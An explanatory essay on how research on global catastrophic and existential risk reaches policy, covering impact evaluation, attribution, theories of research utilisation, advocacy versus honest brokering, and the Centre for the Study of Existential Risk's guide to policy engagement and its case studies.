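# How research on global catastrophic risk influences policy, and how to set goals for that influence and evaluate it

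## What policy impact is, and how it differs from output

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely harm humanity worldwide, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. A small academic field studies both, and many of its members want governments, international bodies and companies to act on its findings. It is hard to establish whether any of them do, and whether the research contributed.

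### The field

People worried about such events before the field existed. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the Pugwash conferences on nuclear arms began in 1957. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treated threats to humanity's future as one subject, whereas earlier writers had mostly studied them separately. Bostrom also defined existential risk more broadly than usual, to include any outcome that would permanently and drastically limit what humanity could become, even one in which civilisation survived but stopped developing too early.

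Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (it closed in 2024). In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The field is still small. *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026) lists CSER and the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago among only a handful of centres that work on several risks; most groups study one, such as climate change or nuclear war. CSER now runs a master's degree, whose first class of about 30 students graduated in July 2026, and some of its researchers have worked in government agencies.

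Much of the money has come from philanthropists. Beard and Torres trace a large share of the growth to effective altruism, a movement that helped found CSER and tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, helps fund the Chicago laboratory. Such donors tend to ask what their money changes. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, lists "counterfactual impact" first among the things to weigh in a grant. This is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it.

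The researchers put the same demand on themselves. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues (2024) call their field an "action-oriented discipline" and treat policy work as an essential part of it. They reason that anyone who studies these risks also looks for ways to reduce them, and this soon leads to the people who run the systems that create or contain the danger. Ideas about which actions are useful have changed, however. According to Beard and Torres, early scholars looked for the trigger of each disaster and a way to remove it, while a more recent group pays as much attention to what makes societies fragile. A ban on one dangerous technology is fairly easy to recognise as a policy success, but a sturdier food system has many contributors, which makes it harder to credit to any one of them.

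### Academic impact and policy impact

Academic impact is influence on other researchers, for example when a paper overturns an old belief or gives people in another discipline a theory they can use. The usual measure is the number of citations.

The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research, gave Britain an official definition of research impact outside universities. UKRI, the national research funder, describes the 2014 round as the first exercise to assess this kind of impact, and universities submitted 6,975 case studies. The REF defined impact as "an effect on, change or benefit to" areas of life beyond academia, including public policy and services, health, the economy, culture and the environment. The fuller text, which LSE reproduces, covers changes in awareness and understanding as well as in behaviour and policy. It also counts the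 prevention of harm or risk, which is what research on global catastrophic risk aims to achieve.

*Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, CSER's 2021 practical guide by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, applies this definition to "policy impact". The REF wrote it for impact of every sort, so the guide's concept of policy impact is very broad. It includes impact in companies and civil society as well as in government, and the guide's examples range from a new Bill in Parliament to a new topic on a technology company's strategic agenda. There is a good case for including companies, because private firms build the most capable AI systems and a firm's internal rules may matter as much as a statute.

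The guide uses the term "policy impact" too broadly when it offers "gaining new skills" as an indicator, because researchers can gain skills without changing policy. Its list of achievements has a similar problem, since it puts written evidence to Parliament, which researchers produced, next to the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government established.

An output is something a research group produces, such as a paper, briefing, workshop or evidence submission. An outcome is a change in what people outside the group know, say or do. Policy impact is a change in policy, or in its effects on the world, that research contributed to. Policy engagement is the activity of dealing with people who make or shape policy, and even a lot of it may or may not lead to outputs, outcomes or policy impact.

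### From a grant to a safer world

Evaluators of aid projects and public programmes arrange these terms in a chain that runs from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impact. In the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), activities use inputs such as money and expertise to produce outputs, and "assumptions" are the conditions that must hold for each step to lead to the next. (Written out in full as a plan, the chain and its assumptions make up a theory of change.)

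In a hypothetical case, three researchers at a British university spend two years studying pandemics that could start with a laboratory accident. Their report recommends that the government license and inspect every laboratory that handles viruses able to cause a pandemic.

| Step | What happens | What an evaluator could observe | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A grant, three salaries, access to accident records | Accounts, contracts | The ministry withholds the records |
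| Activities | Analysis of past accidents, interviews with safety officers, meetings with civil servants | Diaries, minutes | The team never meets the officials who write the safety rules |
| Outputs | A report, a two-page briefing, evidence to a parliamentary committee | The documents themselves | The report comes out after the committee's inquiry has closed |
| Outcomes | Officials learn how common accidents are; the committee repeats the recommendation; the minister adopts it | Interviews, the committee's report, a ministerial statement | Officials agree, but nobody takes on the job; the minister leaves office |
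| Policy impact: the rules | Parliament passes a licensing law and the ministry hires inspectors | The statute, the budget, inspection records | The Treasury pays for four inspectors to cover 300 laboratories |
| Policy impact: the world | Laboratories fix faults, accidents fall and a pandemic becomes less likely | Reports of accidents and near misses | Risky work moves abroad; laboratories hide accidents to keep their licences |

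The researchers have a good deal of control over the first three rows. The later rows depend on other people's decisions, which is why *Results Primer* (2022), a Canadian guide to managing by results, places outcomes within an organisation's area of influence but not entirely within its control. A group can double its output of reports and briefings without changing any official's mind, so counting outputs mostly measures the group's effort.

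Evidence from the bottom of the table also needs careful interpretation. If the new inspectors make it easier for staff to admit mistakes, reported accidents will probably rise in the law's first years even though it is working. An evaluator who had chosen "fewer reported accidents" as the test would judge the law a failure.

Real cases also skip rows. Rios Rojas and colleagues point out that a researcher may take part in a conversation that leaves an official better informed but produces no document or traceable result. The guidance for the next assessment round, REF 2029 (2025), says that the path from research to impact can be indirect and partly a matter of luck. The chain is still useful in such cases, because anyone who uses it to claim an effect has to say which step they have evidence for.

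### Attribution, contribution and the counterfactual

Suppose Parliament passes the licensing law eighteen months after the report appears. In the meantime, a virus has escaped from a laboratory abroad, a national academy has given much the same advice, and an MP has campaigned for inspections. Attribution would be the claim that the report caused the law. Contribution is the weaker claim that the report was one of several causes that mattered, perhaps because ministers took the law's list of viruses from it. However, "attribution" can mean either thing in an evaluation, because the OECD's definition does not require the project to be the sole cause of the change.

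Both claims depend on the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the research or the engagement. Whether either made a difference seldom has a plain yes-or-no answer. The OECD uses the heading "additionality" to list the ways a result can go beyond what would have happened otherwise: it may be larger, better or quicker, occur in a different place, benefit different people, or be something that would not have happened at all. For example, without the report, the law might have come two years later or left out private laboratories.

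For illustration, suppose the yearly chance of a pandemic from a laboratory accident is 1%, and the law halves it. Over the thirty years after it passes, the law cuts the chance of at least one such pandemic from about 26% to about 14%, a reduction of 12 percentage points. But if the report only brought the law forward by two years, it reduced that thirty-year risk by a little under one percentage point. A group that took credit for the whole law would overstate its effect by a factor of about fourteen.

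Counterfactual reasoning can also give too little credit. If the academy and the university team gave the same advice, and either would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so neither gets credit under a strict test even though ministers acted on their advice. The REF has a version of this problem. Its 2029 guidance requires research to have made a "distinct and material contribution", without which the impact would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller, but it also lets several universities claim the same impact. These rules are compatible when each contribution was necessary, but hard to reconcile when one was not needed.

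The checklist in CSER's 2021 guide suggests a way around this problem. Researchers imagine what would have happened without their engagement, then consider whether they raised the probability of a bigger change. Before the outcome was known, the second adviser did raise the probability of a law, because ministers might have ignored the first.

### Why prevention is hard to measure

All policy research faces these problems, and they get worse further down the chain. ECG's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, written for evaluators of development projects, explains why. Close to the outputs, what would have happened without the project is much like the situation before it, so a before-and-after comparison is enough. If an official could not name an accident rate the day before a briefing but quotes the report's figure just after it, the figure very likely came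 from the briefing. Further along, outside factors have more influence, so the comparison no longer works. Research on global catastrophic risk aims to affect outcomes at the very end of the chain, where these problems are worst.

The first difficulty there is that catastrophes are rare. With the same invented figures, the chance of thirty years without a laboratory pandemic is about 74% if the law does nothing and 86% if it halves the risk. Thirty years without one is likely either way, so someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should end up only about 54% confident that the law halved the risk. The evidence is weaker still for rarer events. For extinction, people could only ever record success, because nobody would survive a failure.

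Evaluators also cannot tell a pandemic that inspectors prevented from one that was never coming. Measuring the fall in risk directly would require a trustworthy estimate of the original risk. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, introduce a survey of the methods that researchers use to estimate the likelihood of existential hazards, which found none of them perfect. Even the best-known estimates can be little more than informed guesses. Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years, an estimate that Beard and Torres consider to be of little scientific value. In practice, evaluators have to measure things they can observe, such as inspections carried out or faults repaired, and rely on argument for the claim that these make a catastrophe less likely. That argument may well be sound, but it is not a measurement, and evaluators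 should state which of the two they are offering.

Policy impact can also come many years after the research. For impacts between 2008 and 2013, the first REF accepted research going back to 1993, according to Imperial College London, which allowed for a lag of up to twenty years. REF 2029 accepts research from 2008 onwards for impacts between August 2020 and July 2028. Both exercises count only impacts that occurred within the set period, and the 2029 guidance expressly rules out anticipated impact. A university could claim credit for unsafe laboratories that inspectors had already put right, but not for deaths that the law might prevent in 2050. A funder who looks at the end of a three-year grant will see even less, possibly just the report and a few meetings. If the law passes fifteen years later, most of the officials who read the report will have changed jobs by then.

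Some evidence of policy impact exists but is confidential. The achievements listed in CSER's guide include an assessment of emerging threats at the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and researchers often cannot publish or even describe their advice on such subjects. The guide warns that it can be difficult to track an effect or claim credit for it, and its interviewers asked colleagues whether confidential work had held back their academic careers. Under the REF's 2029 rules, a university may submit a confidential case study if the organisation concerned agrees. The REF team is also working with the government on a secure route for classified case studies, with security-cleared assessors. The public sees little or nothing of these case studies, and the REF team will destroy any that a university has marked "not for publication" once they are no longer needed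 for the assessment.

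## Theories of how research reaches policy

Since the 1970s, political scientists and sociologists have argued that policy seldom follows the neat sequence in the laboratory example, where researchers publish a report, officials learn from it and a minister acts. They have proposed several accounts of what happens instead. Which account a research group accepts affects how it spends its time and what evidence of success it looks for.

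### Answers, ammunition and enlightenment

*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a 1979 article by the American evaluation scholar Carol Weiss, lists seven things people might mean by the "use" of research. The one closest to the laboratory example is problem-solving. Officials agree on a goal, such as fewer accidents, but lack a fact they need to choose between options. They commission or look up a study, and its findings settle the choice. Weiss thought this was rare, because officials often disagree about the goal and the right study is seldom available when they need it.

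In political use, policymakers cite research to support a position they already hold. For example, a minister who wants to license laboratories might quote a report in favour of licensing during a debate. Weiss considered this acceptable as long as nobody distorts the findings and all sides have access to them. It can also affect the result, since a good report may win over undecided legislators. In tactical use, the findings are irrelevant. For example, a government under pressure might commission a study to delay a decision, and the researchers may mistake the commission for progress.

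Weiss thought that research more often has its effect through "enlightenment". Many studies, over many years, change how people think about a subject, and the ideas reach officials through university courses, newspapers, consultants and conversation. An official who assumes that a pandemic could start in a laboratory may have picked up the idea from a dozen places and be unable to name any of them. Weiss warned that bad ideas spread in the same way, since nobody checks them en route. That should worry a field in which a guess as rough as Rees's 50% for civilisation's survival can become famous. (Weiss's other three meanings are the path from basic discovery to application, consultation in which researchers are one group among many, and research as part of a society's general intellectual life.)

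### Two communities

The psychologist Nathan Caplan, also writing in 1979, blamed the neglect of research on a cultural gap between two communities, researchers and policymakers, with different values, rewards and languages. Universities promote researchers for original, carefully qualified papers, while civil servants need usable answers within days and have to defend them to ministers. Papers therefore arrive late, address slightly different questions and go unread. People who accept this diagnosis recommend shorter documents, more contact between the two groups, and science-policy brokers who connect them.

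Such gaps also exist within government. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. One said that a health ministry asking the treasury for "preparedness" money will face pointed questions, because budget officials have no standard definition of the word.

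Critics of Caplan object that he left out the journalists, consultants and lobbyists who carry ideas between the two groups. It is also unclear whether better access to policymakers would help much. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* reports that most people in this field accept that the supply of academic research far exceeds policymakers' demand for it, but disagree about why. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a 2025 forum post about Washington, reports that people without strong credentials can schedule meetings with congressional staff. If so, a group whose advice Congress ignores probably has some problem other than access.

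### Streams and windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, studied federal health and transport policy to learn why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something they ought to fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and discard the unworkable ones. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of minister, lobbying and shifts in the public mood.

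Change becomes possible when problems, policies and politics come together in a short policy window, often because a "policy entrepreneur" has connected them. Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory abroad, researchers already have a licensing scheme, and a new government wants to look competent on public health. An MP who knows all this acts as the entrepreneur by proposing the scheme to the minister. Researchers can also be entrepreneurs. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists, from hidden ones, such as academics and analysts.

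Researchers who start work when the virus escapes will probably be too late. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity close unused. Proposals therefore have to exist before attention arrives. For AI, it may have arrived with the alarm in Congress in September 2026. *The Milton Friedman Model* makes the stronger claim that most policy change outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians currently consider acceptable, is due to advocates who skilfully exploit a crisis.

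A crisis alone is not enough to change policy. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that its effect also depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act. By that reasoning, an outbreak whose origin scientists dispute would do less to improve laboratory safety than a well-documented laboratory leak that killed fewer people. The influence of public attention also varies across parts of an issue. In a 2024 study that Signé reviews, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media led policymakers' attention in Congress when people discussed AI's economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics.

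Later writers divided the policy window in two. Herweg and colleagues distinguish an agenda window, which produces a proposal, from a decision window, which determines whether the proposal becomes law. Veto powers and party numbers matter much more in the decision window. Øvald (2024) thinks the agenda window yields only a commitment to act. In either version, researchers who have persuaded a minister to promise safer laboratories still need someone who can assemble a majority.

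Kingdon's theory is also easy to apply in hindsight, because anyone can identify a window once a law has passed. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. Signé writes that Cairney and Zahariadis tried to make it testable by naming signs that an observer could record in advance. These include a sudden change in a social indicator, an acceptable cost, and a governing party that treats the issue as its own.

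### Coalitions

Paul Sabatier, another American political scientist, thought that researchers had to follow an issue for a decade or more to understand how analysis affects policy. His *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) describes "policy subsystems", the people from different institutions who take an interest in one area of policy. Within a subsystem, officials, interest-group leaders and researchers form coalitions around shared beliefs and coordinate their work for years, so a researcher may have more in common with an allied official than with a colleague.

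Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far the state should restrict people's freedom. Policy core beliefs apply to the subsystem, for example the view that scientists cannot police their own laboratories. Secondary beliefs are narrower, such as which viruses should require a licence. People filter evidence through all three layers, and they remember losses better than gains. They also tend to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, which is known as the "devil shift". New accident figures may therefore change people's views on which viruses should require a licence, but they will seldom turn an opponent of regulation into a supporter. Sabatier expected major change to require an event outside the subsystem, such as a disaster or a change of government.

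Paul Sabatier thought rival advocacy coalitions were more likely to learn from each other when they accept the same measurements, when the question is more about nature than society, and when there is a forum prestigious enough that experts from both sides feel obliged to attend. Asteroid risk largely meets the first two conditions, since astronomers can find and track the objects. The risk from advanced AI meets neither well, which makes a respected forum more valuable there. Experiments can test whether evidence shifts an individual policymaker's beliefs, but a short experiment cannot show whether a coalition will learn over ten years.

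### Four models of research and policy

In 2017 Christina Boswell and Katherine Smith sorted theories of research and policy into four groups by their core assumptions, according to the Royal Society of Edinburgh's *Rethinking Policy Impact literature review* (2022). One group, in which knowledge shapes policy, includes Weiss's enlightenment model and the various attempts to close Caplan's gap. Boswell and Smith thought the REF relied on a simple version of this view, in which researchers produce a finding independently and pass it to policymakers, who adjust their beliefs.

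Other theories instead describe how politics shapes knowledge. Funders and governments influence which questions researchers study, and politicians pick the results that suit them. For example, reviews of drug trials have repeatedly found that industry-funded research is more likely to favour the sponsor. Researchers in a field that depends on a few philanthropists have reason to ask which questions go unstudied for lack of funding.

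Co-production means that research and government continually shape each other. Suppose researchers draw up a list of dangerous viruses and the government bases its licences on that list. Funders then pay for work on the listed viruses, evidence about them accumulates, and the list looks better founded. An evaluator could show that the researchers influenced policy, but could not treat the research as a separate cause that preceded the policy, because the policy also shaped the research.

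The most sceptical theory, which comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, treats science and politics as autonomous spheres. Science sorts statements by whether they are true, while politics sorts them by whether they help someone to gain or keep power, and uses scientific findings only when they serve that purpose. If a minister adopts a report because it embarrasses the opposition, its authors deserve little credit, however good the report is.

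The table applies these theories to a group that wants the government to license laboratories.

| Theory | What the group should do | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | Find out which decision officials face and answer that question before they make it | A written question, the group's answer, and a decision that differs from the earlier draft |
| Political use | Give supporters accurate findings that they can quote | Supporters held their view before the report; undecided members cite it as their reason |
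| Enlightenment | Build up a body of work with other groups; teach and talk to journalists | Officials' assumptions change over a decade, with no single source |
| Two communities | Write in officials' terms, exchange staff, use brokers | Officials ignored the paper but acted on a briefing with the same findings |
| Streams and windows | Draft the rules now and keep them up to date | The draft predates the accident, and the law copies its provisions |
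| Advocacy coalitions | Stay with one issue for ten years; set up a forum that opponents respect | Opponents accept the accident figures while still disliking licences |
| Politics shapes knowledge | Disclose funding; protect research that sponsors may dislike | The group changed its questions or conclusions after pressure from a funder or ministry |
| Co-production | Watch how its own definitions affect both the rules and later research | The law uses the group's list, and research funding follows the list |
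| Autonomous spheres | Do sound research and expect little control over its use | Ministers' papers show what political purpose the report served |

### Where the advice conflicts

A group with one policy officer cannot act on every theory. If Kingdon is right, the officer should draft a bill and keep it current for years, in case of an accident that may never happen. If Weiss is right about enlightenment, the group would do better to spend the salary on teaching and on joint work with other centres. The two approaches can support each other, since a minister is more likely to pick up a draft bill if officials already believe that laboratories are dangerous. However, it is easy to show that a law copies a dated draft, while nobody can trace a general change of opinion to one paper. A funder who insists on traceable results will therefore favour draft bills, even if the slower work achieved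 more. Cairney and Oliver (2018), in *How Should Academics Engage in Policymaking to Achieve Impact?*, criticise universities that tell overly heroic stories about individual academics to do well in assessments.

Some of Nathan and Hyams's interviews fit neither theory. One interviewee persuaded a senior staffer for a US legislator that an aspect of global catastrophic risk deserved more attention. They altered a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to ethics research as a result. The interviewee said the legislator did not really care about the issue. This is one person's account of their own success, but it suggests that a group may need only a sympathetic staffer to change a line in a directive, even if it may need a crisis to get a new statute.

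Caplan's remedy also conflicts with two of the other theories. Clearer writing helps an official who does not understand a finding, but Sabatier would expect it to do little to persuade one who understands the finding and rejects the policy for other reasons. A researcher can often tell the two apart by asking the official to explain the finding. And if politics shapes knowledge, closer contact has a drawback, because researchers who spend more time with officials may start to avoid conclusions that officials dislike.

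Ministers who quote a report may be using it to solve a problem, to support a position they already held, or to delay a decision. The quotation alone doesn't show which, so an evaluator also needs to know what the minister thought before reading the report and what the government did afterwards.

### Why catastrophic risks get little attention

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, gave several reasons why governments do too little about global catastrophic risks, including the psychology of unlikely disasters and the lack of any central authority over the world's states. Nathan and Hyams note that people tend to judge how likely something is by counting past cases, and human extinction has none. Posner compared these risks to a tsunami that kills 150,000 people once a century. That averages 1,500 deaths a year, which would justify a good deal of spending on warnings, but in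 most years nobody dies and the spending looks wasteful.

Short terms of office make this worse, because most of the law's benefit comes after the minister has left. With the invented figures from the laboratory example, the licensing law cuts the chance of a pandemic during a minister's four years in office from about 4% to about 2%. There will probably be no pandemic in those years with or without the law, so voters see inspectors and higher costs, and the minister gets no credit for the lower risk.

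The benefits also cross borders. Suppose a programme costs Britain £1 billion and is worth £20 billion to the world, spread evenly by population. Britain has just under 1% of the world's people, so its share is less than £200 million, and a treasury that counts only domestic benefits will refuse. The United States, with about 4% of the population, would receive roughly £800 million and would also refuse at that cost. Each country would gain if all of them paid, but each would prefer that the others pay. This does not excuse every failure to act, because if the same programme were worth £200 billion, Britain's share alone would exceed the cost.

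Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described similar pressures from the inside. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat emergencies as exceptional. In late 2019, the same epidemiologist feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened, when it would be too late. Others put more weight on overload, and one compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Terminology can also be an obstacle. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead, while another hoped that generals would soon hear "global catastrophic risk" without thinking of doomsday preppers.

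If politicians neglect these risks because they gain nothing from reducing them, better briefings will achieve little until somebody changes the incentives, but if they are merely too busy, a well-timed briefing could achieve a lot. Nathan and Hyams found evidence of both causes and concluded that the subject often drops off the agenda almost by accident. They cannot tell from their sample which cause is more important, because they found the 16 interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals. Policymakers may also prefer an explanation that leaves them room to do some good.

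Democracies sometimes act early. Fehsenfeld (2021) examined four successful and unsuccessful attempts to pass forward-looking policies in the US Congress, to develop hypotheses for others to test. Even with political support, lawmakers had to impose near-term costs on voters and protect the benefits from later governments. Researchers can help with both, for example by designing a licence fee that starts low or an inspectorate that a future minister cannot easily abolish.

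### Advocate or honest broker

A researcher who has a minister's attention still has to decide whether to recommend a particular policy. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the options, ideally to one, from an honest broker, who tries to widen or clarify them and leaves the decision to the people with authority to make it. For example, an advocate might campaign for laboratory licences, while a broker would set out the likely costs and effects of licences, compulsory insurance, voluntary standards, a ban on the riskiest experiments and no action. Pielke considers both roles legitimate but criticises "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if it followed from the science.

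The case for advocacy is strong when a mistake could kill billions of people, and nobody can learn from an extinction. Opportunities to influence policy pass quickly, and a minister with ten minutes may have no use for five options. If researchers make no recommendations, companies with money at stake still will. Pielke's own contrast between tornadoes and abortion also seems to support advocacy. People in a building with a tornado approaching all want to survive, so facts about its path are enough to settle what they should do, whereas facts cannot settle a dispute about abortion. Global catastrophic risk seems closer to the tornado, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive.

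However, people who agree about survival may still disagree about how likely a disaster is and what they would give up to prevent it. Nathan and Hyams cite Bostrom's argument that unknown dangers from new technologies are a strong reason for world government and unprecedented surveillance of individuals. Such measures might save everyone, but if the danger is not real they could do immense harm for nothing. High stakes therefore make an advocate's errors more harmful, and the probability estimates in this field are often too weakly supported to justify a single recommendation. Reputation also matters over the long periods that Sabatier studied. Once opponents place a researcher in the rival coalition, they will discount that person's evidence, and in a field with only a handful of centres they may discount everyone else's too.

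Whether researchers should advocate one policy or act as honest brokers, who set out a range of options, depends on the proposal. Advocacy is easier to defend for a cheap, reversible measure that helps under most estimates of the risk, such as compulsory reporting of laboratory accidents. For a costly or permanent measure, setting out several options helps protect against the researchers' own mistakes. Pielke thought that a panel with varied views could act as an honest broker more easily than one person. A research centre might therefore publish joint assessments of the options while its members campaign under their own names, as long as officials can tell the two apart.

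## What global risk researchers say works: interviews, a survey and a workshop

In 2021 Rios Rojas and colleagues asked other researchers at CSER how they had dealt with policymakers, and turned the answers into the centre's practical guide. The guide describes procedures in detail, such as how to put evidence before a parliamentary committee. It is much weaker as evidence about what changes policy, largely because it relies on the accounts of researchers at the same centre.

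### How CSER studied its own staff

Nine CSER researchers with experience of policy engagement filled in a survey about which organisations they had worked with, what they had delivered, which methods and publications had helped, how the engagement had ended, and whether the organisation had come back with another project. Six of them then gave 90-minute interviews. The interviewers asked who had made the first contact, what the work had cost, whether the researcher had left out anything controversial, what impact they had aimed for and how they had measured it.

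A science-policy broker and a policymaker, both affiliated to CSER, gave half-hour interviews. They were asked, among other things, whether they had read the academics' papers and why they had trusted those academics. Finally, 26 of the centre's experts went through the parts of the guide in a two-hour focus group and suggested improvements.

The authors published tips and lists of steps rather than individual answers, so readers cannot tell how many interviewees supported a piece of advice or whether anyone disagreed. The only figures they give are for CSER's contacts, which include 51 organisations: 12 from the UK government, Parliament or political parties, 12 from civil society, ten international organisations, nine from industry, and eight foreign governments or their agencies. Each organisation counts once, however long the work with it lasted.

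### Four routes into policy

The guide has six case studies. Two concern a parliamentary group and a bill on future generations, and the other four cover a committee inquiry, a UN agency, a government department and a treaty.

The first of these four began when a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, published an open call for evidence on AI. CSER's researchers wrote their submission in a shared online document. They collected established and new evidence as bullet points, drew diagrams of how the topics were connected, and kept the final paper short. When follow-up questions arrived, they gave each one to the team member who knew most about it, and the co-authors approved the answer before it went out. They later held workshops with other institutions and helped write media articles based on the same work.

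Anyone can answer an open call, so a submission is a good first step for a new researcher but weak evidence of influence. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* is a typical example, sent by Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) to the Cabinet Office during a public consultation. The eight authors answered the government's questions in order, skipping those they were less able to answer. They praised the planned resilience strategy, then asked for specific changes, such as an explicit mention of extreme risks in its opening vision. Such specific requests are useful because anyone can later check whether the published strategy includes them.

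CSER helped the World Health Organization (WHO) design a system for foresight, the organised study of developments that may cause trouble later. The researchers found out what the organisation needed, reviewed the literature on foresight methods and wrote a proposal. They also identified the people to include in an expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. They then designed the system with WHO staff through repeated workshops and interviews, and coached the organisation through its first use. They co-authored two publications with the WHO, which they hoped would strengthen its commitment. They advise others to start small, because a good first job can lead to larger ones.

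CSER reached the Cabinet Office through its networks and a broker then called Alpenglow, now the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The broker trained the researchers in how the process worked and introduced them to officials. Before the meeting, the researchers clarified the agenda and what each side expected, and gathered evidence for each recommendation. In the meeting, they followed a script to avoid missing key points, kept track of the time and answered follow-up questions with evidence.

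The last case concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The researchers started from a weakness they had noticed in the negotiations, and an expert on the convention helped them understand what they could realistically achieve. They talked to the people involved to build trust and learn what those people expected, then invited them to a workshop. Each participant spoke for five minutes under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The researchers wrote versions of the workshop report for different audiences, submitted the report to the convention for circulation and reused it in articles.

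| Route | How it began | Last step the researchers describe | What would show a change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | An open call for evidence | Answers to questions, then workshops and articles | The government adopts a committee recommendation that came from the submission |
| WHO | CSER's contacts and a proposal | First use of the system; two joint publications | The WHO changes a programme because of something the system found |
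| Cabinet Office | Networks and a broker | A discussion with officials | A plan or budget includes the recommendation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A weakness CSER noticed | A report submitted for circulation | A government proposes the report's idea and others agree to it |

Only the WHO case clearly reaches an outcome, because an outside organisation tried a new way of working. The other three accounts end with documents and conversations. These may have led to outcomes, but the researchers' lists of steps don't show any.

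### Timing, partners, uncertainty and politicians

Treaty meetings and parliamentary inquiries have set dates, so researchers can plan backwards from them. Rios Rojas and colleagues give the example of a bioweapons expert who offers advice around July because members of the Biological Weapons Convention meet every December. They also recommend starting policy work well before the research is finished. A team can include it in its grant application and budget, and ask officials which gaps in their information matter most.

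This works for policy windows that are scheduled in advance. Nobody can predict the date of a laboratory accident, but Kingdon's theory suggests that one may create a better opportunity than any scheduled meeting. When Rios Rojas and colleagues launched the guide in June 2021, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute advised scientists to think ahead about events that would catch people's attention, and to be ready when policymakers ask for help.

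The advice on partners is to give each a separate job. For a bill, one might be a politician who can promote it, another a charity that can raise money, and a third a broker who knows the officials. In their 2024 version of the guide, Rios Rojas and colleagues add that surprising allies who bridge a political divide can be particularly effective, although broad alliances are harder to coordinate. Sabatier's work on coalitions suggests that surprising allies help because people may listen to someone from their own side.

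Researchers should say clearly when a number is an estimate, explain the assumptions behind it and check that officials have understood. Otherwise officials may mistake a judgement for the result of a quantitative analysis. This is good advice, because the field's estimates are so rough. However, the guide's checklist also includes a reminder that policy audiences often like quantitative data, and a question about whether researchers' narratives appeal to the emotions. A frightening story that includes a number may persuade a minister because the minister forgets how uncertain the number is.

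Rios Rojas and colleagues also recommend concentrating on a few members of Parliament. They think one politician who will work hard on an issue is far more useful than several who would vote for it but never make it a priority. Researchers should meet such politicians one to one, learn what they care about, and explain how a proposal would affect their legacy and why it will not lose them votes. Anyone who asks for more money for one purpose should also be able to say what could receive less.

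Lord Bird was a committed sponsor of the future generations bill, which passed the House of Lords but ran out of time in the Commons. A few champions may therefore help more in the agenda window than in the decision window.

### Misconceptions and costs

Rios Rojas said at the launch that one aim of the guide was to "debunk myths about policy work". These myths include the beliefs that engagement starts after publication, that governments want advice only from scientists and engineers, and that impact requires a change in the law. According to the guide, researchers also don't need to take special courses or understand the policy cycle before they give advice, because policymakers want their expertise and will usually manage the process themselves.

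That last reassurance is only partly convincing. In the Biological Weapons Convention case the researchers relied on someone who knew the process, and a broker trained them before they met the Cabinet Office. Somebody on the team needs to know the procedure, though it probably doesn't have to be the specialist.

Rios Rojas and colleagues describe several drawbacks of policy work for researchers. Credit is difficult to claim, the work takes time from research, and officials sometimes never use the advice. Application forms for jobs and fellowships generally have a section for peer-reviewed publications but none for policy engagement. A professor with a permanent post can accept these drawbacks more easily than a researcher on a two-year contract. Rios Rojas and colleagues recommend that universities give weight to policy skills when they hire.

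They also list eleven benefits of policy work. Ten go to researchers or their institutions, including new contacts, skills, reputation and consultancy fees, and the eleventh is "a better world". Researchers could therefore find policy work rewarding even if it changed no policy, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of its effect.

### Stepping stones to nuclear disarmament

In the cases above, policymakers were at least willing to listen. Paul Ingram, a CSER researcher who co-wrote the 2024 version of the guide, has worked on the harder problem of influencing governments that see the proposed change as a threat to their security. He had previously tried protest, electoral politics, think tanks, television, unofficial dialogue and training officials, according to the slides for his talk *A personal journey through the nuclear disarmament ecosystem* (Ingram, 2024).

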